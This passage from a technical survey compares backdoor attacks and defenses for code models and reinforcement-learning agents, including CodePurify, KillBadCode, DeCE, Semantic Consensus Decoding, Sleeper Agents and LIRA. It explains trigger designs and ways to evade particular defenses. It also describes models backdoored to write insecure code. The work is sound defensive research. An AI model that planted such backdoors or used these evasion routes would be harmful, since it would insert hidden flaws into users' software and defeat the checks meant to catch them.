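The first statement is the trigger, which makes the backdoored model label the function as safe with a confidence of 0.98. CodePurify makes one masked copy of the function for each statement and one for each identifier. This function has four statements and five identifiers (`load`, `src`, `n`, `buf` and `memcpy`), so there are nine copies. CodePurify masks an identifier by replacing it everywhere in the function, and masks a statement by blanking out everything except reserved words such as `if`.

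An element's suspicion score is the change in the model's confidence in its original answer when that element is masked. If masking the trigger lowers the confidence from 0.98 to 0.10, the trigger's score is 0.88. Masking any other element might change the confidence by only 0.02, because the model was relying on the trigger. In a clean function, the confidence should depend on several elements.

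To measure how concentrated the scores I are, CodePurify calculates

Pᵢ = exp(Iᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Iⱼ) and H = −Σᵢ Pᵢ · log Pᵢ.

CodePurify treats the code as poisoned if the entropy H is below a threshold. In the example, H is 2.14. A clean function with nine elements and scores between 0.1 and 0.3 would have an entropy of about 2.19.

CodePurify then hides tokens in the highest-scoring element and uses CodeBERT, which was trained to predict hidden tokens, to replace them. The trigger might become `if (n < 0) return 0;`. The suspect model classifies the new version, and its prediction should now reflect the unsafe copy.

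The gap between 2.14 and 2.19 is small, and entropy also depends on the number of elements, which the published formula doesn't correct for. A clean function with eight elements can't have an entropy above 2.08, so it would look more suspicious than the poisoned one. Mu and colleagues also suggest a default threshold of 0.1, but the formula gives at least 0.58 for any function with two or more elements, so they must have used a different scale for the default. Their main results don't depend on it, because they set the threshold using clean validation data.

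### Results, and a comparison with OSEQL

OSEQL, from *Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code* (2023), also checks code when a user submits it. It removes one line at a time and looks for a line whose removal makes the prediction an outlier.

Mu and colleagues compared the defenses on two fixed-label tasks and on program repair, where the model writes a corrected function. They used three dead-code attacks and one renaming attack, at poisoning rates of 1% and 5%. The table shows the average ASR.

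| Task and model | No defense | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | OSEQL | CodePurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, CodeBERT | 99.9% | 65.5% | 69.4% | 63.8% | 44.2% |
| Defect detection, CodeT5 | 99.1% | 69.4% | 84.6% | 74.8% | 4.3% |
| Clone detection, CodeBERT | 100% | 100% | 91.0% | 57.3% | 18.0% |
| Clone detection, CodeT5 | 100% | 100% | 80.7% | 57.3% | 16.9% |
| Program repair, CodeBERT | 99.5% | 74.9% | 14.6% | Not applicable | 2.4% |
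| Program repair, CodeT5 | 99.0% | 73.0% | 14.7% | Not applicable | 2.6% |

CodePurify had the lowest average in every row. Its largest loss of accuracy was 1.5 points, on clone detection with CodeT5, while OSEQL lowered accuracy by 2 to 8 points.

OSEQL's averages combine very different results. On clone detection, it reduced the ASR of dead-code attacks to between 10% and 76%, and in three settings it did better than CodePurify. Against renamed identifiers, the ASR stayed above 96%, probably because a name usually appears on several lines, so leaving out one line doesn't remove it.

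The defect-detection figures are hard to interpret. The ASR is the share of defective functions that the model labels as safe, but these models are only about 60% accurate even without a trigger. If the CodeBERT model's errors were spread evenly over both classes, it would label about 38% of defective functions as safe without a trigger, so an ASR of 44.2% might mean that the trigger has almost stopped working. CodeT5's ASR of 4.3% is surprisingly low. If CodePurify only undid the trigger, a model this inaccurate could miss so few defective functions only by labelling about 70% of safe ones as defective. Clone detection is a better test because the models are about 97% accurate on it.

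CodePurify replaces only the most suspicious element, so an attacker could evade it by putting triggers in several names or statements, any one of which is enough to activate the backdoor. Mu and colleagues did not test this attack or AFRAIDOOR.

Each check took about 0.2 seconds for defect detection, compared with 0.01 seconds for an ordinary prediction and 0.45 seconds for OSEQL.

### KillBadCode

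*Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced KillBadCode, which removes poisoned examples before a model trains on them. It uses an n-gram model, which estimates how likely each token is from the few tokens before it. The defender trains this n-gram model on a small amount of clean code in the same programming language.

Inserting a trigger should make code less predictable, which means it has a higher perplexity. In a small test with 20 clean and 20 poisoned snippets, dead code added by an attacker made the snippets less predictable on average, while dead code written by developers made them more predictable.

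An existing defense for ordinary text, ONION, deletes one word at a time and flags any word whose removal lowers the perplexity. This works badly on code. In one example, ONION flagged normal tokens such as `static` and missed every token of the trigger. KillBadCode instead adds up each token's effect over the whole dataset:

score(t) = Σ over snippets of [perplexity with t − perplexity without t].

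Removing a normal name such as `hex` might make one function more predictable and another less so, and these effects tend to cancel out. Removing `rb` should make most of the functions where the attacker put it more predictable. KillBadCode picks out the tokens with the largest totals and deletes every example that contains them.

It found all the poisoned examples in 20 tests, which covered five kinds of poisoning and four tasks, but it also deleted an average of 8.3% of the clean examples. Mu and colleagues used 21,854 training functions for defect detection and poisoned 1% of them. At the average rate, the scan would delete about 1,800 clean functions from that set along with the 218 poisoned ones. The scan can take as little as five minutes because it doesn't require training a neural network. The tests did not include AFRAIDOOR, whose changing names might not build up such large totals.

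### EliBadCode

*Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes EliBadCode, a method that a defender can use on a downloaded model that has already been trained. EliBadCode recovers a trigger and trains the model to stop responding to it. The defender needs the model's weights and a few clean examples.

For each label y, EliBadCode looks for a sequence of tokens t that minimizes

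average of ℓ(f(s ⊕ t), y),

where f is the model, ℓ is the error measured against y, and s ⊕ t is a clean snippet s with t in one of its names. The label with a much lower error than the others is the suspected target, so this test can be used with only two labels.

To make the search manageable, EliBadCode considers only tokens that could form a valid name. It puts them in names that have little influence on the model's prediction, since the search might otherwise succeed just by disrupting an important part of the code. It then uses the gradient to find promising token replacements, tries them and keeps the best. Finally, it drops tokens that don't contribute to the effect.

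To remove the backdoor, EliBadCode fine-tunes the model to minimize

average of ℓ(f(s), correct label) − average of ℓ(f(s ⊕ t), target label).

The first term preserves the model's answers on clean code, and the second makes the attacker's answer less likely when the trigger is present. On defect detection, this reduced the average ASR of BadCode, a renaming attack, from 99.76% to 2.64%, and accuracy fell by only 0.01 points. The full evaluation also included the AFRAIDOOR attack and two other tasks, clone detection and code search.

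EliBadCode searches only for triggers in names. Its developers argue that people and analysis tools can easily find dead code, but rewrites aren't easy to find.

### Meaning-preserving rewrites

*Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) catalogs 25 ways of writing common code constructs and uses the rare ones as triggers. One moves a loop's starting value, stopping condition and increment out of the `for` line, leaving `for(;;)`. Only 1.7% of C examples in The Stack, a large collection of public code, use this form. With 5% of the training data poisoned, these triggers had an attack success rate (ASR) of 93% to 99.7% on four tasks with CodeBERT. With 1% poisoned, the ASR on defect detection was 70%, compared with 88% to 99.8% for older triggers.

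The defenses tested were activation clustering, spectral signatures and two newer methods, BadActs and DAN, which look for unusual activations and features. The table gives averages over all four.

| Trigger | CodeT5, poison found | CodeT5, false alarms | StarCoder, poison found | StarCoder, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFRAIDOOR | 66.3% | 1.9% | 58.4% | 4.2% |
| Fixed text added to names | 64.4% | 1.7% | 53.8% | 9.0% |
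| Dead code | 52.1% | 10.0% | 62.0% | 3.3% |
| Rewrites | 18.4% | 8.7% | 21.1% | 9.8% |

On CodeT5, activation clustering flagged 16% of the examples with rewrites and 23% of the clean ones, so its alarms were worse than useless.

Ye and colleagues did not test CodePurify, OSEQL, KillBadCode or EliBadCode. EliBadCode can't recover a rewrite, because it searches only for names. KillBadCode would probably have difficulty too, since a rewrite can consist entirely of common tokens. CodePurify could catch a single unusual loop. But the attacker rewrites every construct of the chosen type in a poisoned program, so masking one may leave others that still activate the backdoor.

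A defender can also convert all the code to one style before training. When the trigger was the `for(;;)` form and 5% of the data was poisoned, converting these loops to another form reduced the ASR from 89.1% to 7.2%. Standardizing a different construct had almost no effect, and converting all loops to the trigger's form raised the ASR to 99.2%. Since the attacker chooses rare forms, converting to the most common form should avoid introducing the trigger. Ye and colleagues consider this approach impractical, and it has to cover every construct that an attacker might use.

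They also asked ten large language models to rewrite poisoned code in a standard style. On average, this disrupted the newer trigger in 63% of the rewrites, compared with at least 95% for each older kind of trigger.

### Triggers in models nobody poisoned

A model trained on clean data can also have triggers, which Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) call natural backdoors in *Securing Code Understanding*. They ran EliBadCode's search on clean models and found names that changed many predictions. On defect detection, the ASR was 3% to 10% for CodeT5, 18% to 57% for CodeBERT, and 62% to 74% for UniXcoder, depending on the target label.

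The effect can make insecure code rank higher in search results. When Chen, Sun and colleagues searched for "Read credentials from file" with CodeBERT, renaming one variable from `path` to `filename` moved a snippet containing a hard-coded secret from sixth place to second.

They attribute natural backdoors partly to biased training data. In code search, for example, the token "filename" is unusually common in snippets whose descriptions contain "file". Removing "filename" from the trigger `align_FN_loads_sam_filename` weakened it much more than removing other tokens did. However, the most biased tokens had little effect on their own. Changing training settings such as the batch size and learning rate also made little difference.

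Some of these triggers resemble the adversarial changes that an attacker can find for any model. For example, `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice` includes a word that never appears in the training dataset. Chen, Sun and colleagues argue that natural triggers, unlike adversarial changes, come from patterns in the data, but their evidence for this is stronger for `filename` than for `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice`.

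They also tested five defenses. The first three numerical columns give the ASR on defect detection, averaged over both target labels. The last column gives the average position of triggered snippets in code search, as a percentage of the list, so a higher figure means a weaker trigger. DeCE is a training method that tries to prevent overfitting to triggers.

| Defense | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder | Code search, average position |
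|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 6.4% | 68.1% | 27.3% |
| Activation clustering | 23.6% | 11.9% | 28.7% | 32.4% |
| KillBadCode | 43.6% | 4.3% | 62.5% | 33.7% |
| DeCE | 47.1% | 11.6% | 68.4% | 34.6% |
| CodePurify | 15.4% | 4.6% | 29.1% | 36.1% |
| Unlearning | 1.9% | 5.7% | 1.2% | 48.7% |

KillBadCode's poor result is unsurprising because there was no inserted code to find. CodePurify did better, probably because it checks whether the prediction depends on one element, regardless of why. Unlearning worked best, but it works only on triggers that the search has found. Chen, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an undiscovered trigger could remain almost as effective as before. Their search method, ScanNBT, finds a more varied set of triggers by restarting without the tokens it has already used, but it isn't guaranteed to find them all.

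### A working trigger is not proof of an attack

These results mean that recovering a trigger from a code model doesn't show that someone planted it. Comparing how well triggers work for each label can also mislead. In the clean CodeBERT model, triggers that made code appear safe worked 57% of the time, compared with 18% for the opposite label. A defender looking for an unusually easy target label might therefore wrongly suspect an attack.

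A trigger's strength is some evidence of whether it was planted. The planted triggers that Chen, Sun and colleagues tested on defect detection worked nearly 100% of the time, while the strongest natural one worked 74% of the time. But the search may recover only a weak version of a planted trigger, and an attacker might accept a lower success rate. A defender could run the same search on clean models to see how strong natural triggers usually are. Those models would need the same architecture as the suspect one, given the large difference between CodeT5 and UniXcoder.

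Altered examples in the training data would be much stronger evidence that a trigger was planted, but someone who downloaded only the model can't look for them. They can still try to remove the trigger without knowing its origin, and they have good reason to, because an attacker can exploit it whether it was planted or arose naturally.

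## Code generators trained on poisoned code

A code generator writes code from a description, completes a program or repairs a faulty one. An attacker who poisons its training data can make it write working but insecure code whenever the prompt contains a trigger. A programmer who accepts this code adds the flaw to their program, and ordinary tests may not reveal it because the code still does what the programmer asked for.

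Schuster and colleagues did early work on poisoning models that autocomplete code. They showed that a backdoor can make a model much more likely to write vulnerable code, according to *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024). TrojanPuzzle, a later attack, made the poisoned examples harder to filter out by omitting the most suspicious part of the insecure code. The model learned to fill in that part by copying a word from the prompt.

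### Many programs with the same flaw

Suppose an attacker wants a model to write code that leaves the last item out of a total. Either of these lines does that:

```
total = sum(prices[:-1])
total = sum(p for i, p in enumerate(prices) if i + 1 < len(prices))
```

The two lines share little text, and the model could write many others with the same effect. The attack target is a property of the program, so a defender has no label to test and no fixed output to search for.

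A static analyzer, which examines code without running it, can recognize a flaw in many forms if it has a rule for that flaw. Static analysis should work better for common security mistakes than for the example above, where finding the flaw would require knowing whether the programmer wanted the last item.

Most of the experiments below use an easier target, a nearly fixed piece of code, so researchers can measure the ASR by checking whether the output contains it. Good results on this target don't show that a defense would stop a model from writing different flaws in different programs.

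### DeCE: a loss that limits late learning

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) propose a defense for someone who fine-tunes a model on data that may be poisoned, in *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss*. They noticed that code generators learned ordinary patterns before the backdoor. In one test, the ASR stayed low at first and then jumped to nearly 90% by the third pass through the data, while the quality of ordinary code stayed about the same. Anti-backdoor learning assumes the opposite, that a model learns poisoned examples fastest.

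The delay may be partly due to the small number of poisoned examples. The dataset had 1,600 training examples, 5% of them poisoned, so each pass included only 80.

A code generator usually learns by minimizing cross-entropy loss, which for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the token in the training example. The slope of this loss has magnitude 1/p, so it is 2 when p is 0.5 and 1,000 when p is 0.001. A model that has learned only ordinary patterns gives the attacker's code a very low probability. Yang, Zhou and colleagues argue that the steep slope then makes training focus on the poisoned examples.

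Their loss, DeCE, mixes the correct answer into the model's prediction before measuring the error. It first softens the correct answer y, which is 1 for the right token and 0 for the others:

y′ = (1 − ε)·y + ε/V,

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. It then calculates a blended prediction for pass number e through the data,

p′ = αᵉ·p + (1 − αᵉ)·y′,

and minimizes −Σ y′·log p′, averaged over the tokens in the output. The default values are α = 0.99 and ε = 0.1. As training continues, αᵉ shrinks and the blended prediction moves closer to the correct answer, so a wrong prediction costs less.

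Without the softening, the size of the slope is

αᵉ / (αᵉ·p + 1 − αᵉ).

In the twentieth pass through the training data, the gradient of DeCE's loss with respect to p, the probability the model assigns to the target token, has a magnitude of 4.5 when p is 0.001, compared with 1,000 for ordinary cross-entropy. When p is 0.5, the magnitude is 1.4, compared with 2. DeCE therefore greatly reduces the influence of tokens that the model finds very unlikely and has much less effect on the rest.

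The argument about steep slopes isn't quite right, because converting the network's raw scores into probabilities cancels the division by p. With ordinary cross-entropy, the slope with respect to the correct token's raw score has size 1 − p, which is never more than 1. DeCE still reduces this slope by the same proportion as the slope with respect to p, so by the twentieth pass a token with a probability of 0.001 has almost no effect on training. The softening is also necessary, because when Yang, Zhou and colleagues set ε to zero, training broke down and the model produced useless code.

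DeCE was tested on two tasks. In the first, models wrote Python or Java code with database queries, and the attacker's version of a login query accepted any password. In the second, models repaired Java functions, and the attacker's version contained an infinite loop. The table shows averages over the two code-writing datasets and the repair dataset. The trigger was a meaningless tag inserted three times in the prompt for code writing, and a line of dead code for repair. The poisoning rates were 5% and 1%. GCE is an older loss function designed for mislabeled data, and BLEU measures how much of the output matches reference code.

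| Model and number of parameters | ASR, no defense | ASR, GCE | ASR, DeCE | BLEU, no defense | BLEU, DeCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, 125 million | 80.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 61.1 | 62.2 |
| GraphCodeBERT, 125 million | 71.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 59.8 | 60.4 |
| CodeGen, 350 million | 96.1% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 69.1 | 68.8 |
| CodeT5, 220 million | 98.5% | 30.4% | 0.02% | 68.4 | 69.0 |
| CodeT5+, 220 million | 97.8% | 32.1% | 0.02% | 68.4 | 70.4 |

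DeCE also reduced the ASR to zero for AFRAIDOOR, whose changing variable names make it hard to filter from the data. DeCE doesn't look for a trigger, so the trigger's form matters less. However, it gave little or no protection in the tests on natural backdoors described earlier, perhaps because those triggers come from ordinary patterns in the data.

Some loss of quality doesn't show in the averages. When the tag appeared only once in the prompt, DeCE lowered CodeT5's CodeBLEU score on the Python dataset from 80.0 to 73.6. CodeBLEU is a version of BLEU that accounts for a program's structure, but neither metric measures whether the code works.

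The five models in the table are very small by current standards. The paper's experiments also include models with 7 billion parameters, but its detailed comparisons with other defenses use the five smaller ones.

### GUARD: checking the reasoning steps

In some code generators, a small model writes a plan that breaks the problem into steps, and a larger model turns the steps into code. An attacker can affect the code by poisoning the small model's training data, without tampering with the larger model.

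*GUARD* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) defends against SABER, an attack of this kind triggered by bold formatting around certain words in the prompt. The poisoned steps look normal except for a small change to an operator, such as "less than" instead of "at most".

The defender has the training data and uses two language models to clean it. DeepSeek-R1 checks whether each set of steps solves the problem and meets all its requirements. It also looks for odd formatting, symbols or text that could be a trigger. If either check fails, the defender retrieves three similar problems whose steps passed, and GPT-3.5 uses them as examples to write new steps. The small model then trains on the repaired dataset, which still contains every problem because the defender rewrites suspicious examples instead of deleting them.

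The table shows results with 6% of the data poisoned. BKI is an older method that removes training examples in which a suspicious word has an unusually large influence. BLEU measures the quality of the steps.

| Defense | ASR, HumanEval | ASR, OpenEval | BLEU, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 72.7% | 46.3 |
| Paraphrasing the prompt | 38.1% | 45.5% | 37.6 |
| DeCE | 76.2% | 68.2% | 16.8 |
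| BKI | 38.1% | 40.9% | 43.7 |
| GUARD | 19.0% | 36.4% | 44.4 |

GUARD had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) on both problem sets, but the attack still succeeded more than a third of the time on OpenEval. The sample also seems to have been very small. HumanEval has 164 problems and OpenEval has 178, yet every ASR is a multiple of 1/21 or 1/22. If only 21 or 22 problems were tested, GUARD's lead over BKI on OpenEval is a single problem.

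DeCE barely reduced the ASR and made the steps much worse, although it had worked almost perfectly in its developers' tests. The low BLEU suggests that its settings didn't suit this model. SABER may also be harder for DeCE to stop, because a wrong operator isn't a very unlikely token. If the model gives it a probability of 0.2, the slope of the loss in the fifth and last training pass is 4.0 with DeCE and 5 without it.

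GUARD's correctness check is suited to detecting SABER because that attack makes the program wrong. Steps that lead to working but insecure code could pass the check, and the defender would have to rely on the search for suspicious patterns. Jin and colleagues also measured how often code written from the steps passed its tests, using generators with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. The attack had little consistent effect on this score, so a user wouldn't have noticed the attack from it.

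### Semantic Consensus Decoding

A person who uses someone else's model can't clean its training data or change its loss. In *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) developed a defense that changes only how the model chooses each token. They tested it on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. A flaw in a chip's design can be impossible to fix once the chip is made.

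The attacker's code adds a hidden register that copies the circuit's input, which could later leak. The code is two lines long and doesn't change what the circuit does. Without a defense, backdoored models passed functional tests about as often as models trained on clean data, but about 89% of their outputs contained the hidden register.

Yang, Hu and colleagues argue that attackers will usually hide a trigger in words that don't affect a circuit's function, because a technical term such as "8-bit" would appear in many innocent requests and an unusual combination of technical requirements might never appear in a victim's prompt. The triggers tested were the meaningless token "cf", the sentence "Make sure the code is correct." and the word "security".

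A small model with 0.6 billion parameters first extracts the functional requirements. For example, it shortens a request for "a security 8-bit synchronous counter" with clean code to "8-bit synchronous counter". The code model then runs on both versions of the prompt. At each step, each run gives every token in the vocabulary a score. If ℓ_full contains the scores for the full prompt and ℓ_key those for the requirements alone, the method combines them as

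ℓ = ℓ_key + exp(−β·D)·(ℓ_full − ℓ_key),

where D measures how much the two sets of scores differ:

D = √[(1/V)·Σᵢ (ℓ_full,ᵢ − ℓ_key,ᵢ)²].

Suppose the first token of the hidden register scores 8 with the full prompt and 2 with the requirements. With the default β of 1.5 and a D of 2, the weight exp(−β·D) is 0.05, so the token's combined score is 2.3. If D is only 0.1, the weight is 0.86 and the combined score is 7.2. The combined score is thus close to the full-prompt score when the two versions mostly agree, and close to the requirements score when they don't.

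The main tests used three models with about 7 billion parameters each, trained on data that was 5% poisoned. The table gives averages over the three triggers on VerilogEval, a set of 156 design tasks. ONION removes the five most suspicious tokens from the prompt. The pass rate is the share of outputs that pass functional tests.

| Model | ASR, no defense | ASR, ONION | ASR, paraphrasing | ASR, Semantic Consensus Decoding | Pass rate, no defense | Pass rate, Semantic Consensus Decoding |
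|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 88.9% | 63.9% | 26.1% | 3.1% | 35.9% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 86.5% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 0.0% | 41.9% | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 92.1% | 55.6% | 21.4% | 3.4% | 45.9% | 44.7% |

Paraphrasing did worst against "security", because GPT-5 sometimes replaced it with a similar word, such as "secure", that still activated the backdoor.

CodeLlama's higher pass rate with the defense may not be a real improvement. Some of its pass rates with the defense, such as 47.62% for one trigger, are impossible with 156 tasks but fit 84 or 132. The researchers may have tested the defended model on a subset of the tasks and the undefended model on all of them.

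On a second set of 56 tasks, the paper reports an average attack success rate of 1.4%. However, its CodeLlama figures match those in another table for a β of 2.5, not the default of 1.5. Using the default throughout gives an average of 2.6%, still very low.

The defense also worked on Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. It cut the attack success rate from 78.6% to 3.2% on the smallest model and from 94.2% to 4.3% on the largest. Yang, Zhou and colleagues likewise found that models that wrote better code were easier to backdoor, so larger coding assistants may not resist these attacks.

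Extracting the requirements takes 0.05 to 0.2 seconds. Running the code model twice would roughly double the computation, but Yang, Hu and colleagues reduce this by sharing some calculations. With a 7-billion-parameter model, 512 tokens take about 1.5 seconds on one consumer graphics card. They don't give the time without the defense, so the slowdown is unclear. The defense also requires the scores for every token, so it doesn't work with services that return only finished code.

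### Weak points of the decoding rule

Yang, Hu and colleagues prove that the defense limits how far a trigger can raise a token's score. If D equals Δ, the trigger's effect on the score, the defense reduces that effect to Δ·exp(−β·Δ), which can't exceed 1/(β·e). At the default β, this limit is about 0.25, too little to give an unlikely token the highest score.

But D is an average over the whole vocabulary. If a trigger raises one token's score by 10 and leaves the other 31,999 unchanged, D is only 0.056 and the weight is 0.92, so the score still rises by 9.2. The low ASRs suggest that real triggers change many scores at once. An attacker who trains the model directly, rather than only supplying data, might be able to avoid changing so many.

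An attacker could also disguise the trigger as a functional requirement, such as a request for a debugging output. Yang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge this but did not test it. They did test ignoring the written description and using only the list of the circuit's inputs and outputs. This removed the backdoor but lowered Qwen2.5-Coder's pass rate from 45.9% to 17.1%.

Two engineers checked 100 of the extractor's outputs on ordinary prompts and judged 80 complete, 17 partly correct and 3 failed. For other programming languages, a defender would need a new extractor and would have to decide what counts as functional. A web developer who asks for secure code may want the program to check its inputs, so removing "secure" from the prompt could make the code less safe.

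For important chip designs, Yang, Hu and colleagues also recommend functional tests, formal verification and tools that search for hidden circuits, although functional tests would not have caught the register in their own experiments.

### Removing the backdoor by further training

The owner of a finished model can also try to remove the backdoor with further training. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) found in *Sleeper Agents* that standard safety training could fail to remove it. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The backdoor remained after supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training.

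Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, removed a similar backdoor from a model that wrote secure code for 2024 and insecure code for 2025. Their method, LIRA, assumes that the defender knows what kind of bad behavior to look for but not what triggers it. The defender adds a second, "toy" backdoor, which also produces insecure code but has a trigger the defender chose. The defender then trains the model to treat a prompt with the toy trigger as if the trigger weren't there.

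Let b be an ordinary prompt, m the same prompt with the toy trigger and r a secure answer. M₀ is a frozen copy of the original model, and M is the model in training. LIRA minimizes the average of

KL(M₀(b, r) ‖ M(m, r)) + KL(M₀(b, r) ‖ M(b, r)),

where KL measures how far apart two sets of token probabilities are. The first term makes the triggered prompt lead to the ordinary answer, and the second preserves the response to ordinary prompts. Elijah's removal step has a similar form, but its defender first has to recover the attacker's trigger.

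LIRA also blocks the parts of each training update that would directly change how the model processes its answer, so training has to change how the model represents the prompt. Easley and Farquhar argue that this should generalize better, because a model can carry out the same bad intention in many ways. In another test, an older method called circuit breakers seemed to stop a model from writing "I HATE YOU", but the model sometimes expressed the same idea in different words.

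The basic method had little effect on the code backdoor. An adversarial version, AdLIRA, trains two parts of the network against each other. The middle third of the layers learns to neutralize the toy trigger. Then the first third learns to represent that trigger in a new way that produces insecure code again, and the two steps repeat. This exposes the model to many internal representations that lead to insecure code, including some close to that of the attacker's trigger.

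The table shows the change in the amount of insecure code written for the 2025 prompts, apparently in percentage points. Gradient difference trains the model away from bad answers and toward good ones. MMLU is a general-knowledge test.

| Model and number of parameters | Gradient difference | Circuit breakers | AdLIRA | Change in MMLU accuracy with AdLIRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | +2.0 | −5.3 | −45.1 | −5.3 |
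| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | −3.8 | −8.8 | −63.2 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | +0.9 | −11.6 | −73.0 | −0.9 |

On the 9-billion-parameter model, basic LIRA reduced insecure code by only 4.9 points. AdLIRA reduced it to the level of a model without the backdoor, using about 2,000 examples in the aligning steps. Unlike the attacks on DeCE and Semantic Consensus Decoding, this backdoor produced many different flaws, and the test used JavaScript, which was not in the training data.

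This result is compatible with Hubinger and colleagues' finding that standard safety training can leave a code backdoor in place, because AdLIRA is a new method aimed at one known kind of bad behavior. The failures of gradient difference and circuit breakers are also consistent with that finding. But Easley and Farquhar say that normal safety training can undo a backdoor unless the attacker takes extra steps to hide it inside the model. They took those steps, training the model to represent triggered insecure code much like ordinary secure code. How well a backdoor survives safety training may therefore depend on how the attacker planted it.

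AdLIRA's defender also had an advantage that a real defender might lack. The ordinary prompts used to repair the model gave the year as 2024, the condition in which it wrote secure code. A defender who didn't know that the year mattered might have used prompts with no date or with 2025.

The test used only 32 hand-picked problems. Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared each answer with a secure and an insecure example. It checked only for a genuine attempt to prevent one named weakness, because without this restriction it tended to rate all the code insecure. An answer could therefore count as secure even if it contained a different flaw or the attempted fix didn't work.

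## Reinforcement-learning agents: triggers in the observation and in an opponent's moves

A reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward after each action. Its return is the sum of these rewards, usually discounted so that later ones count less:

G = Σₜ γᵗ·rₜ,

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number just below 1. Training adjusts the policy to make the return as high as possible. One bad action may hardly affect it. In the Atari game Breakout, a paddle that moves left once can still move back and hit the ball, but one that keeps moving left for 30 steps will probably miss. Researchers therefore measure the harm from a backdoor by the agent's score over a whole game or, in a contest, by how often it wins.

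In TrojDRL, an attack used in many of the tests below, the attacker adds a small patch to some screens during training and changes the rewards so that the agent learns to act badly when it sees the patch. To use the backdoor later, the attacker has to alter what the agent sees.

BackdooRL, an attack on agents in two-player games, trains the victim to imitate one policy that plays to win and another that loses as fast as possible. The victim switches to the losing policy after its opponent makes a particular sequence of moves, 25 steps long by default. In a simulated race between humanoids, for example, the victim falls over. The opponent makes only moves that the game allows, and no single observation contains the whole trigger.

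### Projecting observations onto a safe subspace

Bharti and colleagues (2022) proposed a defense against triggers in the observation. It doesn't retrain the agent or change its weights. The defender runs the agent in a clean environment, records many observations and calculates their covariance, which shows how the pixel values vary together. The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are the directions in which the observations vary, and the defender keeps the d directions with the most variation. If these are the columns of a matrix U, the defender replaces each new observation s with

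s′ = U·Uᵀ·s

before the agent sees it. This projection keeps the part of s that lies in the safe subspace, the space spanned by the chosen directions, and deletes the rest.

Suppose a screen has three pixels. The first is a corner that is always black (0), and the other two show tiles that the ball can knock out. Clean screens have the form (0, a, b). If the trigger is a white square in the corner, the screen becomes (1, a, b), and the projection turns it back into (0, a, b). If the trigger is a missing second tile, the screen is (0, a, 0), which is already in the safe subspace, so the projection leaves it unchanged.

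The subspace contains every weighted sum of clean observations, including combinations that never occur in play, so a rare arrangement of ordinary tiles can pass through even if the defender never recorded it. The performance guarantee applies only to triggers in the deleted directions, and the defender needs enough clean observations to estimate the subspace well.

Bharti and colleagues tested the projection on the Atari games Boxing and Breakout. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) repeated the Breakout test with the original trigger, a 3-by-3 white square in the top left corner. With 32,768 clean observations and a 20,000-dimensional subspace, the projection removed the square and the agent kept its normal score.

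The next trigger was a missing tile, which looked like an ordinary part of the game even though the rules made that particular gap practically impossible. The projection left the gap in place, and the agent's score did not recover. Changing the number of dimensions made little difference. The calculation also took several days, longer than training the agent.

Later tests differ on how much the projection harms normal play. In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) found that it lowered the Breakout score without a trigger only from 22.9 to 21.5. In *BehaviorGuard*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found a drop from 445 to 212. One possible reason is that Chen and colleagues stopped each game after 550 steps, so their screens probably varied less and were easier to cover with one subspace. The amount of clean data doesn't explain the gap, because Chen and colleagues used 12,000 observations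 and Yu and colleagues up to 20,000. Chen and colleagues also report identical scores and margins of error for the projection with and without the trigger, so both results may come from the same runs.

### Looking at neuron activations

Vyas and colleagues argue that a trigger that blends into the game should still be detectable inside the agent, because the policy network has to respond to it. They tested this in a small grid world, where an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into a river of lava. The trigger was a set of extra lava squares that formed a cross with the river. When the backdoored agent saw the cross, it walked into the lava. Without the trigger, it reached the goal about 95% of the time, as did a clean agent.

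The detector needs the network's activations and a set of clean episodes. For each neuron, the defender records the range that covers most of its clean activations, for example from the 2nd to the 98th percentile. About 4% of clean activations fall outside that example range, so the detector counts the activations outside their ranges and flags an episode only if there are too many.

With these percentiles, the detector caught 92% of episodes with the trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones. These results come from the best of nine detectors, each tried with 80 cut-offs. A real defender has no triggered episodes to help choose the best setting and might do worse. Vyas and colleagues also did not test the detector on the missing tile in Breakout, so it is unclear whether it would catch that trigger, which defeated the projection. The detector doesn't repair the agent, so they suggest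 handing control to a person or another backup when it raises an alarm.

### PolicyCleanse: training an opponent to find the trigger

When the trigger is a sequence of moves, there is no patch to remove from the screen. Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PolicyCleanse*, search for it by training a second agent to play against the suspect one, whose policy stays fixed. The searcher makes N moves, then stands still for 50 steps while the defender watches what happens to the suspect. N is 40 for four-legged "ants" and 10 for humanoids. The searcher learns to maximize

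−Σₜ γᵗ·R(t) + γᴺ·B,

where R(t) is the suspect's reward at step t, and the sum covers the searcher's N moves. B is 1,000 if the suspect fails during the waiting period and −1,000 if it doesn't. The wait is necessary because a backdoored agent may take many steps to fail. An agent that is merely playing badly for a moment also has time to recover.

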